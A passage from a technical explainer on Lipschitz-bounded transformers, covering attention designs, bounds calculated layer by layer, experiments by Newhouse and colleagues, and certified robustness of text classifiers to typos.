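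A standard transformer with normalization before each block has a finite Lipschitz bound if ε is positive, because attention only receives vectors of limited size. But in a model with 24 blocks, the normalization layers alone can contribute a factor of 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰, to the bound.

Ordinary residual connections double the network's Lipschitz bound at every block whose own bound is 1, so 24 such blocks multiply it by about 17 million.

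### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a squared distance. The score becomes −‖q − k‖²/√d, where q is the query, k is the key and d is the number of entries in each. The query and key matrices must also be equal, because otherwise the attention still has no Lipschitz constant.

In the example, the scores become −(t − x)² for the earlier token and 0 for the current one. A distant token now gets almost no weight, so its size hardly affects the output. The slope with respect to x is at most about 1.3 for any t.

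The proven bound still depends on the number of tokens. If the size of a change is measured by its largest entry, each token is a single number, and all weights equal 1, the bound is about 19 for 1,000 tokens and 43 for a million. The bound for the Euclidean norm has an extra factor of √N for N tokens, although numerical searches suggest this factor may be unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues tested the design on predicting the next character in Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. With a constant learning rate, the best ordinary transformer had 8 layers and reached a test loss of 1.017, and training failed beyond 10 layers. Transformers with distance-based attention reached 1.008 with 12 layers and trained stably with 18, the most that fit on one GPU.

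Forcing each attention block's Lipschitz constant down to 1 hurt performance more. Dividing each block by its proven bound raised the loss of a 6-layer model from 1.023 to 1.103. Adding layers reversed most of this increase, bringing the loss to 1.029 at 16 layers. These experiments changed only the attention blocks, so they did not produce a small bound for a whole transformer.

### LipsFormer

*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) modified all the problematic parts of a vision transformer. Its replacement for layer normalization, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its attention rescales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1, with a small ε to avoid division by zero. Each residual connection computes x + α · block(x), where α is learned and starts small.

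Suppose the network has M residual connections, every block has a bound of at most κ, and α = 1/M. The bound for the whole network is then at most

(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ.

With κ = 1, this is 2.72 at any depth. But the proven bound for LipsFormer's attention is far above 1. Its largest term is

2N(N − 1) · τ · ‖W_K‖ / √ε,

where N is the number of tokens, τ multiplies the scores and ‖W_K‖ is the spectral norm of the key matrix. With N = 128, τ = 12, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight norms of 1, the attention bound is about 4 × 10⁸. The bound e^κ for the network is then a number with about 170 million digits. Newhouse and colleagues also point out that the official code sets ε to 0, for which the formula gives no finite bound. Even with a positive ε, the guarantee covers only the start of training, since nothing limits the weights or α afterward.

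LipsFormer's smallest version reached 83.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet without learning rate warmup, compared with 82.7 percent for CSwin, a similar standard model. In shorter runs, restoring either layer normalization or dot-product attention made training fail. These results support the claim about stability, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker because Qi and colleagues also added convolutions. Removing them lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, about as much as LipsFormer's lead.

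### Dividing the scores by d

In *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which an attention block has a Lipschitz bound of 1. They measure a change to the input by its largest RMS norm at any one token, so the bound does not depend on the length of the text.

Their attention divides the dot product of q and k by d instead of √d. If both vectors have RMS norm at most 1, their dot product is at most d, so the score is at most 1. Changing the query by Δq then changes each score by at most the RMS norm of Δq. The output is a weighted average of the value vectors v, so it can change through the weights or through the values themselves:

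‖change in output‖ ≤ ‖Δv‖ + ‖v‖ · (‖k‖ · ‖Δq‖ + ‖q‖ · ‖Δk‖).

If q, k and v all have RMS norm at most 1, the right-hand side is at most ‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖. All three changes come from the same input, so with weight norms of 1, their sum is at most three times the input's change. Dividing the output by 3 brings the block's bound down to 1.

Nair's constant of 1/2 does not improve this result because it applies when scores and weights are measured in the same norm. The argument here uses the largest change in any score and the total change in the weights, and the softmax's constant for that pair of norms is 1.

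Large and colleagues also turned each residual connection into a weighted average,

(1 − a)x + a · block(x),

where a is 1 divided by the number of residual connections. If the block has bound 1, the average has bound (1 − a) + a = 1, so depth no longer matters.

The conditions limit how selective attention can be. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, an attention head can give at most 0.7 percent of its weight to any one token. Larger queries and keys would allow more selective attention but raise the Lipschitz bound.

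Large and colleagues wanted learning rates that transfer between model sizes, so they did not need a strict Lipschitz bound. They kept layer normalization and limited the weights only at the start of training. They also treated their rescaled GELU as having a slope of 1, although its maximum slope is about 1.6.

### Calculating the bound layer by layer

Newhouse and colleagues used the same attention and residual connections but limited the weights throughout training. They removed layer normalization, divided the GELU by 1.1289 so that its steepest slope is 1, and kept the embeddings at RMS norm 1 or less. Without normalization, later activations can grow, which raises the bound for attention. The calculation therefore has two stages, where double bars around a matrix stand for its RMS-to-RMS norm:

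1. **Bound the activations.** Start with A = 1. After each block, replace A with (1 − a)A + a · g · A, where g is the most the block can enlarge a vector. For an MLP, g = ‖W_in‖ · ‖W_out‖/1.1289. For attention, g is a third of the product of the value and output matrices' norms.
2. **Bound the sensitivity.** Start with L = 1. After each block, replace L with (1 − a)L + a · L · K, where K is the block's Lipschitz bound. For an MLP, K = ‖W_in‖ · ‖W_out‖. For attention with one head and four matrices of norm σ, K = σ² · max(1, σ²A²), where A is the activation bound at that block's input.

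These formulas differ from the published ones in two details. Newhouse and colleagues leave out the factor of a third in the first stage, which gives a valid but looser bound. They also divide the MLP's K by 1.1289, which is not justified because the rescaled GELU already has constant 1. With 12 MLP blocks, this division changes the final bound by at most a factor of 4.3.

The table shows the results for a 12-layer transformer, which has 24 residual connections, so a = 1/24.

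| Norm of every weight matrix | Factor from MLP blocks | Factor from attention blocks | Bound for all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 340 | 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 16 | 6 × 10¹² | 8 × 10²⁶¹ | 5 × 10²⁷⁴ |

With norms of 1, every K is 1, so each step leaves L unchanged, since (1 − a)L + aL = L. With norms of 16, each MLP has K = 256 and multiplies L by 23/24 + 256/24 ≈ 11.6. Twelve MLPs together multiply L by about 6 × 10¹².

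Attention is much worse because its K depends on the fourth power of the weight norm and the square of the activations. With weight norms of 16, the first attention block has K = 65,536 and multiplies L by about 2,700. In the second layer, the activation bound is 47 and attention multiplies L by 6 million. In the last layer, the activation bound is about 2 × 10¹⁸ and the factor is about 2 × 10⁴⁰. Newhouse and colleagues also got a huge bound, 10²⁶⁴, for a trained model with a norm limit of 16.

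Most of the exponent comes from the assumption that every block enlarges the activations as much as its weights allow. If the activations stayed at RMS norm 1, the bound for norms of 16 would be about 10⁵⁴. Kim and colleagues suggested limiting the inputs to each layer, for example with a sigmoid, but warned that this could make gradients vanish. The inputs can also be limited by shortening only the vectors whose norm exceeds 1. This never increases the distance between two vectors, so it avoids the steep slope of layer normalization. But a bound of 10⁵⁴ is still far too large to be useful, so the weights would have to be smaller too.

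### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, showed that a strict bound still leaves a transformer able to represent a wide range of functions. They built both types of block as gradient descent steps on convex functions. The MLP block is

x → x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

which has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm.

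The attention block takes a query vector x and context vectors y₁, y₂ and so on:

x → x − η · (p₁Ay₁ + p₂Ay₂ + …),

where A is a learned matrix and the weights p₁, p₂ and so on are the softmax of the dot products of x with Ay₁, Ay₂ and so on. The slope of the weighted sum is the covariance of the vectors Ay₁, Ay₂ and so on under these weights. A similar variance makes ordinary attention's slope unlimited, but this block subtracts it and limits η to 2 divided by the largest squared length of these vectors. If the context consists of the numbers 0 and t and A = 1, the slope at x = 0 is 1 − ηt²/4, which always lies between 1/2 and 1.

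Another 2026 design, which Furuya and colleagues cite, also derives attention with Lipschitz constant 1 from convex functions. It uses proximal maps, each of which solves a small optimization problem instead of taking one gradient step.

Furuya and colleagues proved that their transformers can approximate any scalar-valued function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 in the query and finite in the context. The inputs must come from a bounded set, but the number of tokens doesn't matter. The proof treats the context as a distribution of vectors and measures changes to it with the earth mover's distance, which Wasserstein GANs also use.

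The constant of 1 holds only while the context stays fixed. Changes to the context have a separate bound, which depends on the depth and the range of the inputs. In a language model, changing one token changes the context for every later token, so the network's overall sensitivity can exceed 1. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

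## What did language models trained with enforced Lipschitz bounds achieve?

Language models with a small enforced Lipschitz bound have so far been either tiny or much less accurate than ordinary ones. Newhouse and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2, and it outperformed a published baseline. On web text, a 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy took four times as much text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee. The constraints did make it possible to train without normalization layers.

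### Lower bounds with Muon

Before training larger models, Newhouse and colleagues compared optimizers and weight constraints in about 2,400 small runs, 1,600 with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 800 with transformers on Shakespeare. For each method, they varied the learning rate and either the strength of the weight decay or the limit on the norms. They compared the lowest validation loss each method reached at each level of the Lipschitz bound.

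As with the image classifiers, Muon trained the Shakespeare transformers to a given loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW did, with either weight decay or spectral normalization. Spectral normalization and the soft cap, which mainly shrinks the largest singular values, gave the lowest losses for a given bound.

On CIFAR-10, AdamW and Muon each had 160 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and 112 combinations of learning rate and norm limit for spectral normalization, so Muon's advantage does not come from having more attempts. However, the norm limits ranged from 2 to 8 for AdamW and from 4 to 10 for Muon, and all the image classifiers used the same random seed.

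Newhouse and colleagues suggest that Muon does better because its updates have a known spectral norm, which turns ordinary weight decay into a strict limit on the weights. *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* (2026) points to a related cause. Early in training, the largest singular value of some matrices grows much faster than the rest, especially in the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs to the hidden state, and Muon suppresses this growth.

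Such a spike raises the Lipschitz bound because the bound depends only on a matrix's largest singular value. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values, all equal to 1. Another matrix with the same Frobenius norm could have one singular value of 5 and 99 of about 0.87. The second matrix would contribute five times as much to the bound, although most of its singular values are smaller.

### An attack test on image classifiers

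To test whether a smaller Lipschitz bound makes a network harder to fool, Newhouse and colleagues attacked two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with three layers of weights and about 45 percent accuracy on unaltered images. They trained one with AdamW and weight decay, which gave a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, and the other with Muon and a soft cap of 3, which gave a bound of 15.2. The average norm per matrix (the cube root of the bound) was about 20 in the first network and 2.5 in the second.

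Two networks were compared on 2,000 test images altered by adversarial changes of increasing size. Larger changes were needed to fool the network with the smaller Lipschitz bound, and its accuracy fell more gradually. On unaltered images, it gave the correct class a lower average probability than the other network did, but that probability fell slowly as the changes grew, while the other network's dropped sharply.

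These bounds use RMS norms. In Euclidean norms they are much smaller, because the input has 3,072 entries and the output has only 10. The bound of 15.2 becomes 0.87, and 7,618.8 becomes 435. If the top score led the runner-up by 1, the margin formula would give a certified radius of 0.82 for the first network and 0.0016 for the second, in the units of the network's input. Newhouse and colleagues did not report certified accuracy, so the experiment shows resistance only to the attacks they tried.

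The 500-fold difference in the bounds may exaggerate the difference in robustness, because dividing all the scores by 500 would lower the bound just as much without changing any answer. Accuracy under attack is better evidence because rescaling the scores cannot improve it, except by making a weak attack fail. But the networks also differed in their optimizers, so the test does not isolate the effect of the constraint. The 45 percent accuracy is also far below that of the certified classifiers designed for CIFAR-10, which exceed 80 percent.

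### A small model of Shakespeare's text

Newhouse and colleagues trained the Shakespeare model, which has three layers of width 256, to predict the next character, using Muon for 2,000 steps. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it reached a validation loss of 1.29 and predicted 60 percent of characters correctly. The baseline from Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT project, which has six layers of width 384, reached a loss of 1.47 after 5,000 steps with AdamW. The best model in the sweep reached a loss of 1.20 with a bound of about 6.

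This shows that a transformer with a small bound can work well on an easy task, but not that the bound improves performance. Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned and that the gain could come from the optimizer. The dataset also has only about a million characters, so the bounded model was trained on it more than 30 times over and the baseline more than 80 times. With this much repetition, a smaller model and a limit on the weights can both help by reducing overfitting. Overfitting is less of a problem for a language model trained on most of its text only once.

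Reaching this loss required raising the norm limit from 1 to about 2. If every matrix had a norm of 2, the layer-by-layer calculation would give a three-layer transformer a bound of roughly 1,000. A bound below 2 therefore implies that most of the matrices finished training with norms well below the limit. This is plausible because the last matrix in every block started at zero.

Newhouse and colleagues also had to give each residual layer half the learning rate of the layer after it, so that later layers learned more than earlier ones. They say they do not know why this was necessary.

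### Models with 145 million parameters

For their larger models, Newhouse and colleagues started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. This was a demanding baseline because contestants had already cut the training text from 8.9 billion tokens in Karpathy's original version to 0.7 billion in the February 2025 record, which took three minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

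They gave it the residual connections, attention and rescaled GELU that their layer-by-layer bound depends on. They removed the normalization layers, QK-norm, the softcap on the logits, and the extra skip connections and learned scales that contestants had added to speed up training. After every training step, they applied one of the constraints to every weight matrix except the embeddings.

The table shows the results on held-out web text. The norm limit applies to the RMS-to-RMS norm of each matrix, and the last column gives the largest single activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

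| Model | Norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 37.4 | 3.491 | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
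| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8 | 3.810 | 71 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2 | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |
| Same design, no constraint | none | none | 0.7 billion | diverged | diverged | – |

The model with a bound of 10 is far weaker than the others. Its perplexity is 156, compared with 27 for the speedrun baseline. A perplexity of 156 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 156 equally likely tokens.

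One likely reason is that weight norms of about 1 keep attention from strongly favoring any token. With norms of 8, attention scores can range from −64 to 64 even if the activations stay at RMS norm 1, so attention can put almost all its weight on one token. The residual connections add another restriction, because each block supplies only 1/24 of the new hidden state and, with a norm limit of 1, cannot compensate with a larger output. Newhouse and colleagues did not test which restriction matters more.

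There are no results for norm limits between 1 and 8, so it is unknown how much accuracy a modest increase in the bound would recover.

Accuracy and the Lipschitz bound can only be compared meaningfully if the scale of the logits is fixed. Dividing the logits of the most accurate constrained model by 10²⁶³ would lower its bound to about 10 without changing its top prediction for any token. But its probabilities would become almost equal, and its loss would rise to about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Newhouse and colleagues chose not to shrink the logits this way, and in the model with a bound of 10 they multiplied the logits by 8.

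The weight limit is probably not the only reason for the fourfold increase in training text, because the constrained models also lost several of the features that make the speedrun baseline fast. The other unconstrained baseline, named after Large and colleagues' Modula software, reached 37.4 percent. With the same amount of text, the soft-cap model scored less than a percentage point lower.

The comparison with LipsFormer, designed by Qi and colleagues, is less informative. Newhouse and colleagues trained it with Muon because it reached only 22.7 percent accuracy with AdamW. But they kept its original practice of randomly skipping each residual connection half the time during training. This guards against overfitting on images and may have slowed learning in a short run on fresh text.

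### How small errors in the norms affect the bound

Newhouse and colleagues applied spectral normalization with two rounds of power iteration per step in 16-bit arithmetic, and the norms typically ended about 10 percent above their limit. This makes little difference in the model with the smallest bound. Norms of 1.1 give its 12 layers a bound of about 1.27, and multiplying by the logit scale of 8 gives about 10, which matches the reported figure.

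At a norm limit of 16, the same error would multiply the bound by about 10²², because the bound grows as roughly the 500th power of the norms. This sensitivity also explains how three models with a limit of 8 can have such different bounds. The bounds of the soft-cap and spectral normalization models differ by a factor of 10²⁴, which a difference of about 17 percent in their norms would be enough to produce.

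The soft cap probably kept the norms lower because Newhouse and colleagues set its strength as if each update could be 20 percent larger than the learning rate, to allow for rounding and for errors in the matrix sign. This margin makes the soft cap the more reliable choice when the limit must hold throughout training. It also had the highest accuracy of the three, but led spectral normalization by only 0.3 points.

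*Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a thesis from two months earlier, gave the same accuracies for the Shakespeare model and the two main web-text models but higher bounds. The bound was 4 instead of 2 for the Shakespeare model, and 600 and 10²⁷⁴ instead of 10 and 10²⁶⁴ for the web-text models. Since the accuracies match, it seems more likely that the calculation changed than that the models did.

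### Stable training without normalization layers

The clearest benefit of the constraints was stability. Without layer normalization, QK-norm or softcapping, the unconstrained model diverged, while all the models with constrained weights trained to the end. This is stronger evidence that constraints can replace normalization than the result from An and colleagues, who kept some of the normalization in their 330-million-parameter model, although it comes from a smaller scale. The modified residual connections and attention were not enough to prevent divergence by themselves, because the model that diverged had them too.

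The constrained models' activations were also small. The largest was 160 in the model that matched the speedrun baseline, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Much of this difference may come from the baseline's activation function, ReLU², which squares positive numbers, so an entry of 385 becomes about 148,000. The Modula baseline's largest activation was 1,464, only about nine times as large as 160.

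Small activations could make it easier to train and run models in low precision, since they fit into number formats with a narrow range. Newhouse and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic for the matrix multiplications in the attention and MLP blocks. They left to future work whether constrained models tolerate lower precision better than ordinary ones.

### Why the bound is so far above the observed activations

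The bound is enormous mostly because it is computed for the largest activations the weights allow, about 2 × 10¹⁸ by the last layer. In the batch that Newhouse and colleagues examined, no activation entry exceeded 160.

If the network could guarantee that limit for every input, the same calculation would give a bound of about 10¹⁰⁷ instead of 5 × 10²⁷⁴, which would still be too large to be useful. A single batch cannot establish that guarantee, because an unusual input might produce much larger activations.

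The rest of the excess comes from multiplying the worst cases of all the blocks, which includes assuming that attention is always at its most sensitive. With two tokens, the softmax has its steepest slope, 0.5, when attention splits its weight equally between them. The slope falls to 0.02 when one token gets 99 percent of the weight, so small changes in the scores barely change the weights.

A local Lipschitz bound covers only inputs near a given one. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound for attention blocks that depends on how the attention weights are distributed, and finds it more accurate than earlier ones. It also adds a loss penalty that lowers the local bound and makes transformers more robust. For typical text, a local bound could be much smaller than a global one, but it would have to be recomputed for each input and would not limit the model's behavior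 everywhere.

It is still unclear how sensitive the 145-million-parameter models are. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as evidence that the bound is loose. This is reasonable but indirect, because a network whose activations stay between −160 and 160 could still jump from one end of that range to the other after a tiny change in its input. A direct test would search for small changes to the embeddings that alter the output as much as possible, as the attack test did for images. This would give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant to compare with the upper bound.

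### Limitations and later work

Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the norm limit or the scales of the attention scores and final logits, so they set them by trial and error. They suggest that slowing the bound's growth with depth may require a different architecture or something other than a global bound. They do not know whether training would stay stable in larger models. On CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare, constrained models reached the lowest losses, which suggested that constraints might speed up training, but this advantage disappeared on web text.

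As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a larger language model with an enforced bound on the whole network. The data release, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks* (2025), includes the trained weights of the two attacked image classifiers and the best Shakespeare model, but not those of the 145-million-parameter models. Anyone who wants to measure the sensitivity of those models would have to retrain them, which takes only 5 to 10 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

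Later work has mostly pursued other goals. Xie and colleagues constrained the weights of much larger models, and Jiang and colleagues constrained the updates, but neither group aimed to bound the whole network. Furuya and colleagues designed a bounded transformer, but their theorem covers what it can represent, not how well it learns. Training it on web text would show whether a different architecture can reach a small bound while losing less accuracy.

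## Can a Lipschitz bound guarantee anything about a language model's behavior?

A Lipschitz bound can guarantee that small changes to a language model's input cause only small changes in its scores. But no bound published so far is small enough to protect a typical prediction when someone replaces a single word. Better analysis could lower some of these bounds, but a useful language model would still have to change its answer when certain single words change. Bounds are more useful when the change is continuous, as with images or rounded weights, or when the distance between inputs is measured in a way that suits text.

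### What the published bounds promise

Newhouse and colleagues did not work out what their bounds guarantee about text, but the norms they report allow a rough estimate. They limit each token's embedding to an RMS norm of 1 and measure an input change by the largest RMS change at any position. Two random vectors of RMS norm 1 with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular, so their difference has an RMS norm of about √2, or 1.41. In the model with a bound of 10, replacing one token can therefore change the logits by at most about 14 in RMS norm. The limit is the same for replacing every token, because the input change is measured only at the position that changed most.

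The RMS norm averages over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the whole change fell on one logit, that logit could move √50,000 ≈ 224 times as far, or about 3,200. With this norm, the margin certificate protects a lead of m over the runner-up against input changes smaller than

m / (√2 · √50,000 · K),

where K is the Lipschitz bound. A lead of 5 makes the top token about 150 times as likely as the runner-up. For m = 5 and K = 10, the certified radius is 0.0016, about 900 times smaller than the distance between two typical tokens.

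Even the most confident prediction this model can make could not be certified against a typical token swap. Its activations never exceed an RMS norm of 1 and the final scale is 8, so the logits have an RMS norm of at most about 8. That limits the lead to about 2,500, and a certificate would need about 4,500. It also means that any two outputs differ by at most 16 in RMS norm, whatever the inputs, so the Lipschitz bound of 14 adds very little.

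In the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the bound guarantees that the logits move by at most 1 only if the input changes by at most 10⁻²⁶⁴. A 32-bit number can't represent a change that small, because the smallest positive one is about 10⁻⁴⁵. A 64-bit number can, but adding such a small number to an embedding entry of ordinary size has no effect, because neighboring 64-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart.

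The small Shakespeare model comes closest to a useful guarantee because it has a bound below 2 and a vocabulary of only 65 characters. If its embeddings also have RMS norm 1, a lead of 10 gives a certified radius of at least 0.44, about a third of the typical distance between two character embeddings.

### How much better analysis could repair

Some of the guarantee's weakness comes from the choice of norm. Assuming a hidden width of 768, requiring all rows of the last weight matrix to have the same length would tighten the guarantee eightfold, because a single logit could then move at most 28 times the RMS limit instead of 224 times.

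Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is much harder. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off, and each combination of these states can give the network a different slope. With 100 neurons, there are up to about 10³⁰ combinations. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard. According to the review by Luo and colleagues, Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even approximating it is hard, assuming that certain logic problems take exponential time, as most computer scientists believe.

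These results concern the worst case, so better bounds for particular networks are still possible. SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's refined method, gives a bound below the product of the spectral norms when the direction that one layer stretches most does not line up with the next layer's. If these directions were random and each matrix had one dominant singular value, the bound would fall by a factor of about π for each pair of neighboring layers. But with random directions, the formula gives no improvement once the second singular value exceeds about 41 percent of the largest. Ratios that high are probably common in matrices trained with Muon and a spectral cap, where many singular values can lie near the limit.

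LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses more information about the activation function. Consider again the network whose first matrix multiplies two entries by 10 and 0.1, and whose second matrix multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product rule gives a bound of 100, although the true constant is 1. LipSDP also uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by d and its output by e, this means that e(d − e) ≥ 0. The method multiplies each neuron's inequality by a weight λ and searches for the weights that prove the smallest bound. For the first entry, an input change of x gives d = 10x, and the final output changes by 0.1e. With λ = 0.01,

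(0.1e)² ≤ (0.1e)² + 2λe(10x − e) = 0.2xe − 0.01e² ≤ x².

The last step holds because x² − 0.2xe + 0.01e² is the square of x − 0.1e. The same argument works for the second entry with λ = 100, so LipSDP finds the exact constant of 1.

The search involves a matrix with a row for every input and every hidden neuron. A 12-layer transformer of width 768 typically has about 37,000 MLP neurons at each position in the text, far too many for standard solvers. LipSDP also assumes that the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which is not true of attention. Newhouse and colleagues mention tightening the bound this way but leave it to future work.

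A local Lipschitz bound covers only inputs near a given one. In a ReLU network, many neurons stay on or stay off for all of these inputs, so only the rest need a worst-case assumption. Fast-Lip, from 2018, uses this to prove a bound. CLEVER, from the same year, samples slopes near the input and estimates the largest one statistically, which is more accurate but doesn't give a proven bound. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP finds exact local constants with integer programming, but only for small networks.

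Attention has a Lipschitz bound only if its inputs are limited in size, but *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that this is a minor restriction in practice, because a language model has only finitely many possible inputs. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), the bound also grows with text length, as √n for n tokens. With 1,024 tokens, that is a factor of 32 per attention layer, or about 10¹⁸ over 12 layers. Newhouse and colleagues' norm avoids this growth.

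The bound for the softmax alone is nearly tight. Nair measured the softmax's sensitivity on attention scores from PIQA, a commonsense test. The largest values were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, just below the theoretical limit of 0.5. A tighter bound for the whole network would therefore require showing that its parts do not all reach their worst cases together.

### Why a tight bound would still not fit text

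A model that completes "The capital of France is" must change its answer when "Italy" replaces "France". Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 10 higher than the logit for "Rome" on the first prompt and 10 lower on the second. The switch requires only these two logits to change, by 10 each, so a Lipschitz constant of about 0.045 is enough if the two countries' embeddings are √2 apart. Guaranteeing that no such token swap can overturn a lead of 10 would require a bound below about 0.022, which would also prevent the correct switch from "Paris" to "Rome". A better proof could not resolve this conflict, because the model's task requires the answer to change.

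A local bound avoids this conflict only if it covers a small enough region. Random embeddings are all about √2 apart, so a region large enough to include one typical replacement for a word includes about half the vocabulary.

Text also changes only in discrete steps. Inserting a word shifts the position of every later token, and even a one-letter typo can split a word into different tokens.

Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of meaning. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, including opposites such as "increase" and "decrease". Two sentences with the same meaning may share almost no words. Under a Lipschitz bound, such a paraphrase counts as a large change, while inserting "not" counts as no larger a change than inserting "very".

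Text generation can turn a small change in a model's logits into a large change in its output. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 percent, and the program always picks the more likely one. Moving one logit by 0.005 can reverse the choice, and the model then continues from different text. Random sampling avoids this sudden switch, but the chance of picking a different token accumulates over many steps. If no logit moves by more than 0.002, two runs whose random choices are matched as closely as possible have at most a 0.1 percent chance of picking different tokens at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance that they diverge can still reach 63 percent.

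Finally, a smooth model can be consistently wrong. A model that gives the same harmful answer to every prompt has a Lipschitz constant of 0. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) found a mild version of this problem when they trained small classifiers to tell positive from negative movie reviews. With ordinary training, one classifier had 89.0 percent accuracy, but none of its answers could be certified. With a strong penalty on the Lipschitz bound, it had 56.2 percent accuracy and 55.7 percent certified accuracy, about the same as always giving the more common answer.

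### Certificates for typos

To get more useful certificates, Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced distance between embeddings with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into another. For example, the distance between "cat" and "cart" is 1. They built a classifier, LipsLev, in which each edit can change the lead of one class over another by at most 1, so a lead of 2.7 guarantees that two edits cannot change the answer.

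The inner layers work with sequences of vectors, so the proof uses a distance between such sequences. This distance is the smallest total over all ways of lining up the two sequences, where each matched pair adds the distance between its vectors and each unmatched vector adds its norm. One edit to the text changes the embedded sequence by at most the largest embedding norm or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A convolution uses each vector in several neighboring outputs, so it can multiply the change by at most the sum of the norms of its kernel's slices. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's bound, which keeps the bound for the whole classifier at 1 or less.

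The table gives percentages for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. For the third column, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the classifier on every text one edit away.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Correct after any one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| Review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
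| Full reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

For news topics, about 13 points of accuracy are lost because some edits do change the answer, and another 23 because the bound is loose. The fake-news figures are the most encouraging, but they come from only 50 texts.

Computing a certificate for a news text took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for testing every edit. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because the classifier adds up evidence over the whole text while one edit affects only a small part of it.

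LipsLev has a single convolutional layer and reads one character at a time, so it is far simpler than a language model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that extending it to transformers would require a Lipschitz bound for the tokenizer, which turns characters into tokens, and for attention under edit distance. Transformers that read individual characters would not need a tokenizer, but they perform poorly on some classification tasks.

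Randomized smoothing also works for text. *CERT-ED* (2024) classifies many copies of the text, each with random parts deleted, instead of adding noise. If each token is deleted with probability p, all r replaced tokens disappear with probability pʳ, which leaves the same text as deleting those positions from the original. The probability of any answer can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.9 and answer probabilities of 95 and 5 percent, the certificate covers five replacements, but the classifier receives only about a tenth of the text.

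### Rounded weights and private training data

Lipschitz bounds are more useful for changes to weights than for changes to words, because weights are continuous. The norm of a weight change limits how far the layer's output moves, and the rest of the network can multiply that movement by at most its own Lipschitz bound. Suppose rounding changes a matrix by 0.001 in RMS-to-RMS norm, the input has RMS norm 1, and the rest of the network has a bound of 10. The logits then change by at most 0.01 in RMS norm, although a single logit could still move by about 2. Newhouse and colleagues suggest quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, as one use for such bounds. The same calculation applies to small changes in activations.

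They also point to differential privacy, which guarantees that a trained model depends very little on any one training example. The usual method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. Computing and clipping a separate gradient for every example takes extra time and memory. If a bound on the network's sensitivity to its weights already limits every gradient, clipping is unnecessary. Béthune and colleagues developed this approach in *DP-SGD without clipping* (2024).

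The bound still has to be reasonably tight. If the proven bound is 100 but most gradients have length 1, training needs 100 times as much noise as it would with clipping at 1. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ would require so much noise that the model could not learn.

### The Lipschitz condition in AI debates

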